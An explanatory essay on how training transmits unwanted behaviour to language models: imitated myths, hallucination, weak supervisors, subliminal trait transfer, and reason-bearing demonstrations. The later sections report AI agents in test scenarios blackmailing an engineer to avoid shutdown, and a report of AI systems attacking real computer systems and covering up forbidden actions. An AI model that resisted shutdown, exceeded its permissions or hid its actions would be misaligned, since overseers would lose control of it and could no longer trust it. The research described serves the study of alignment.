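In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict large amounts of human writing. If people often repeat a falsehood, predicting it lowers the loss. Suppose 70% of the web pages that answer a certain question repeat a myth. A model that imitates those pages perfectly gives the myth a probability of 70%, and if it always chooses the most likely answer, it states the myth every time. A small model that hasn't learned which myth goes with the question might give it a probability of only 20%, so in this example the model that imitates people better is less truthful.

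In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions about subjects such as health, law and finance that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They concluded that training with an objective other than imitating web text was more promising for improving truthfulness than making models bigger.

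Developers have since added such training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. The 2021 scores therefore show the effect of imitating the web and don't indicate how truthful current assistants are. The added training can still fail to correct a myth if the raters believe it too.

### Experts who know facts the model lacks

A specialist's correct answers can still teach a model to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Suppose a historian answers 100 questions for a training set, and the model already knows 80 of the answers. Training pushes the model to give the historian's answers to the other 20 as well, though it has no basis for them. A simple rule that fits all 100 examples is "always answer confidently". This is a form of the imitation gap, because the historian draws on knowledge that the model doesn't have.

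In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained models to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The models learned these examples much more slowly than the others, and their tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, rose in proportion to how many they learned. Stopping the training early should avoid much of the harm, since the model learns the familiar examples first.

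Later work helps explain how the habit spreads. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Kang and colleagues that models respond to unfamiliar questions the way they were trained to respond to unfamiliar facts. If so, replacing the historian's 20 answers with "I don't know" should teach the model to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. But the right labels then depend on what the model knows, so the developer has to test it before writing them, and they may be wrong for the next model. Sun and colleagues found that training on new answers has another side effect, making the words in those answers more likely even in unrelated contexts.

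The format of the training data may also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach Anthropic's Claude models the contents of their constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. They wrote the information as ordinary documents, then rewrote each document as a chat in which the assistant answers a user's question. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of recall and hallucination than models trained on the chats. The researchers suggest that a model is used to absorbing facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar facts could teach it that the assistant makes things up.

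### Weaker supervisors

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, were interested in how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They studied a version of the problem with a small model in place of the person:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model trained on those labels.
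3. Another copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, to show how well it could have done.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (larger model with correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the larger model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the larger model. A student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none of it.

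The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
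| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The student's copying error, as defined earlier, is negative because its departures from the supervisor are mostly corrections. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already has much of the knowledge a task requires, so the weak labels only need to show it which task to do. The supervisor's mistakes may also be harder to fit than the correct answers, since they come from the limits of a different model.

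A student can still learn its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, which would recover none of the gap. Some students got worse well before they had seen all the training examples once. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels, which a real supervisor would lack.

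A high rate of agreement also reveals that the student is copying its supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, they can both be right on at most 60%, so they must share mistakes on at least 15%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

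The researchers reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer. If this term outweighs the label, a student that leans towards "yes" can keep that answer when the supervisor's label is "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped less, or did harm, when student and supervisor were similar in size. It can presumably also reinforce the student's mistakes.

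Using models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, improved results in chess. This helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervision by people could be harder than supervision by a small model. Pretraining includes a great deal of human writing, so models may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. The students' pretraining also included human-level answers to similar tasks, whereas the pretraining of a model that surpasses people will include few answers at that model's own level.

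### When does a student copy its supervisor's errors?

Suppose a supervisor marks scanned essays and gives extra credit for length and neat handwriting. A student model learns to predict the marks from typed copies. It can learn the preference for length, but the typed copies don't show the handwriting. If handwriting is unrelated to anything in the text, its effect averages out over many essays.

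Say the supervisor's mean squared error is 5, of which 1 comes from length and 4 from handwriting. A student with unlimited data ends up with an error of only 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) presents the general rule, which Charikar and colleagues derived in 2024:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε).

The disagreement is the mean squared difference between the student's marks and the supervisor's. In this example it is 4, and the remainder ε is zero. The rule assumes that the student could represent the correct marks and that training brings it as close to the supervisor's marks as its abilities allow. Because of these assumptions, the rule does not mean that every disagreement is good.

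If length contributed 4 to the error and handwriting 1, instead of the reverse, the supervisor would be just as accurate but the student's error would be 4. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a similar example with two cases. The supervisors' average error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can do worse than its supervisors because it also makes errors of its own.

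A more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student. Suppose a second supervisor ignores handwriting but has an error of 3 from length. This supervisor is more accurate than the first, whose error is 5, but trains a student with an error of 3, while the first supervisor's student has an error of 1. Li and Cai proved that a developer who weights several supervisors by the supervisors' errors can do arbitrarily worse than one who uses the best weights, as measured by the error the student could have avoided.

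Even an unlimited number of unlabelled examples cannot determine how much weight each supervisor should get. Li and Cai constructed two situations with identical supervisor labels but different correct answers. The first supervisor should get five eighths of the weight in one and three eighths in the other. A modest number of correct labels can resolve this, since they are only needed to compare a few candidate students. The theory covers students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

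Burns and colleagues' students saw the same text as their supervisors, so hidden information, like the handwriting, can't explain why they didn't copy everything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier explanations, which rely on the student's greater capacity, penalties that keep it simple, or stopping its training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. It adds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

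A student can also fail to outperform its supervisor when its examples differ from those the supervisor learned from. For example, a supervisor might learn to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly all of them stand on grass, then label photographs in which many stand on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analysed misleading patterns of this kind in a simple regression model. With enough labelled examples, the student always beat the supervisor if the pattern was equally common in both sets of data, but otherwise it could fail to do so even with unlimited examples. The paper's remedy is to retrain the student only on the examples where it is most confident.

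### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, the unwanted lesson has been visible in the labels, at least to somebody who knew the right answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which it was not, and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
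2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that code and written reasoning can also carry a trait, and that when a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly as each student taught the next. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student can also become more likely to show traits similar to the teacher's.

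A toy example shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference. Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its liking for cats is b. A developer creates a cat-loving teacher by raising b to 1, which also changes the number output from 0 to 1. The student starts from the original model and trains only on the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises a and b equally until they add up to 1, so the student ends with b at 0.5, half the teacher's liking for cats.

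Now suppose the student is a different model, in which the liking for cats is a − b. The same training again raises both parameters to 0.5, but the liking stays at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first result, showing that under certain conditions a student that starts with the same weights as the teacher moves towards the teacher when it trains on the teacher's outputs. They found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary.

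*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises it, instructing the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar list. The second paper also points out that most experiments cannot show whether a student has acquired the preference or has just become more likely to mention the animal in general.

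### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition with families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The results for the Pythia family, whose members here have 160 million parameters, were as follows:

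| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

Teachers' preferences for particular animals passed to students of different sizes and architectures, so shared weights are not strictly necessary for transfer. Transfer is usually far weaker without them, but the median increase in the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal reached 61 points between models that differed in both size and architecture.

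In on-policy distillation, by contrast, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote, students picked up the teacher's preference about as well when their base model differed from the teacher's as when it was the same. In tests with larger models and other model families, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer may be easier to explain, because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word, including "bear", even when the text never mentions animals. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Some remained when teacher and student were the same model, but almost none when a Pythia model taught a larger one.

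Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all of a much smaller model with a suitable learning rate, so training the whole model is not a dependable safeguard.

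It is also unclear which feature of the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data eliminated the signal in earlier experiments. Tang and colleagues instead drew every number at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one to begin an answer. These random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another model family.

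A developer who removes every mention of a trait from the training data may therefore fail to remove the trait. Using a teacher from a different model family than the student's should help when the student trains on recorded answers, but perhaps not in on-policy distillation. Testing the teacher for the trait first is sensible, but the result may not show how much of the trait the student will pick up. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated the preference at the beginning and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups were about equally biased, but the first group passed on much less of the bias.

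### Demonstrations that include reasons

Even a teacher with no unwanted traits has to choose what to demonstrate. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with tests in which an AI system, acting on its own in a fictional workplace, can act unethically. In one test, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

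The researchers tried to fix this by demonstrating good behaviour in similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of such dilemmas, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did nothing wrong. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The AI took the right action in both sets, but it explained its ethical reasoning more often in the second, whereas in the first it might just continue its work. In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faces a difficult ethical choice, and the AI gives advice.

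| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, although the data looked much less like the tests. It also led to better results on a separate set of automated audits, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar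 situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

One explanation is that an action shown without reasons is consistent with too many policies. An AI that doesn't blackmail the engineer may object to blackmail, may have missed the opportunity, or may have learned to be careful whenever an email mentions a shutdown. These policies produce the same actions in the training cases but differ elsewhere. Written reasons help to distinguish them, and because the loss covers every token, the model learns to produce the reasons as well as the action.

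The quality of the reasons mattered more than the subject. Claude drafted each response in the advice data, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

The hidden instructions complicate this explanation. The researchers had a model write answers under an instruction, then removed the instruction before training a closely related model on the answers. This is also the set-up for subliminal learning, so some of the improvement could have come from that instead of from the stated reasons. Repeating the experiment with answers from an unrelated model, or from people, would help to separate the two effects.

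Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contains no example answers to users. They suspected that when Claude faced situations its safety training had not covered, it relied on the text about AI systems it had been trained on, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. The advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning.

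### How far does the training carry over?

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

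The two accounts are compatible. The test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, which is an example of what Lindsey describes. The effect of the advice data did carry over, but only from one set of Anthropic's tests to another, and mostly on older and smaller Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

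Other evidence suggests that good results can extend beyond one dataset. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. Developers have no such measure for misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet, so they have to rely on the training carrying over to it.
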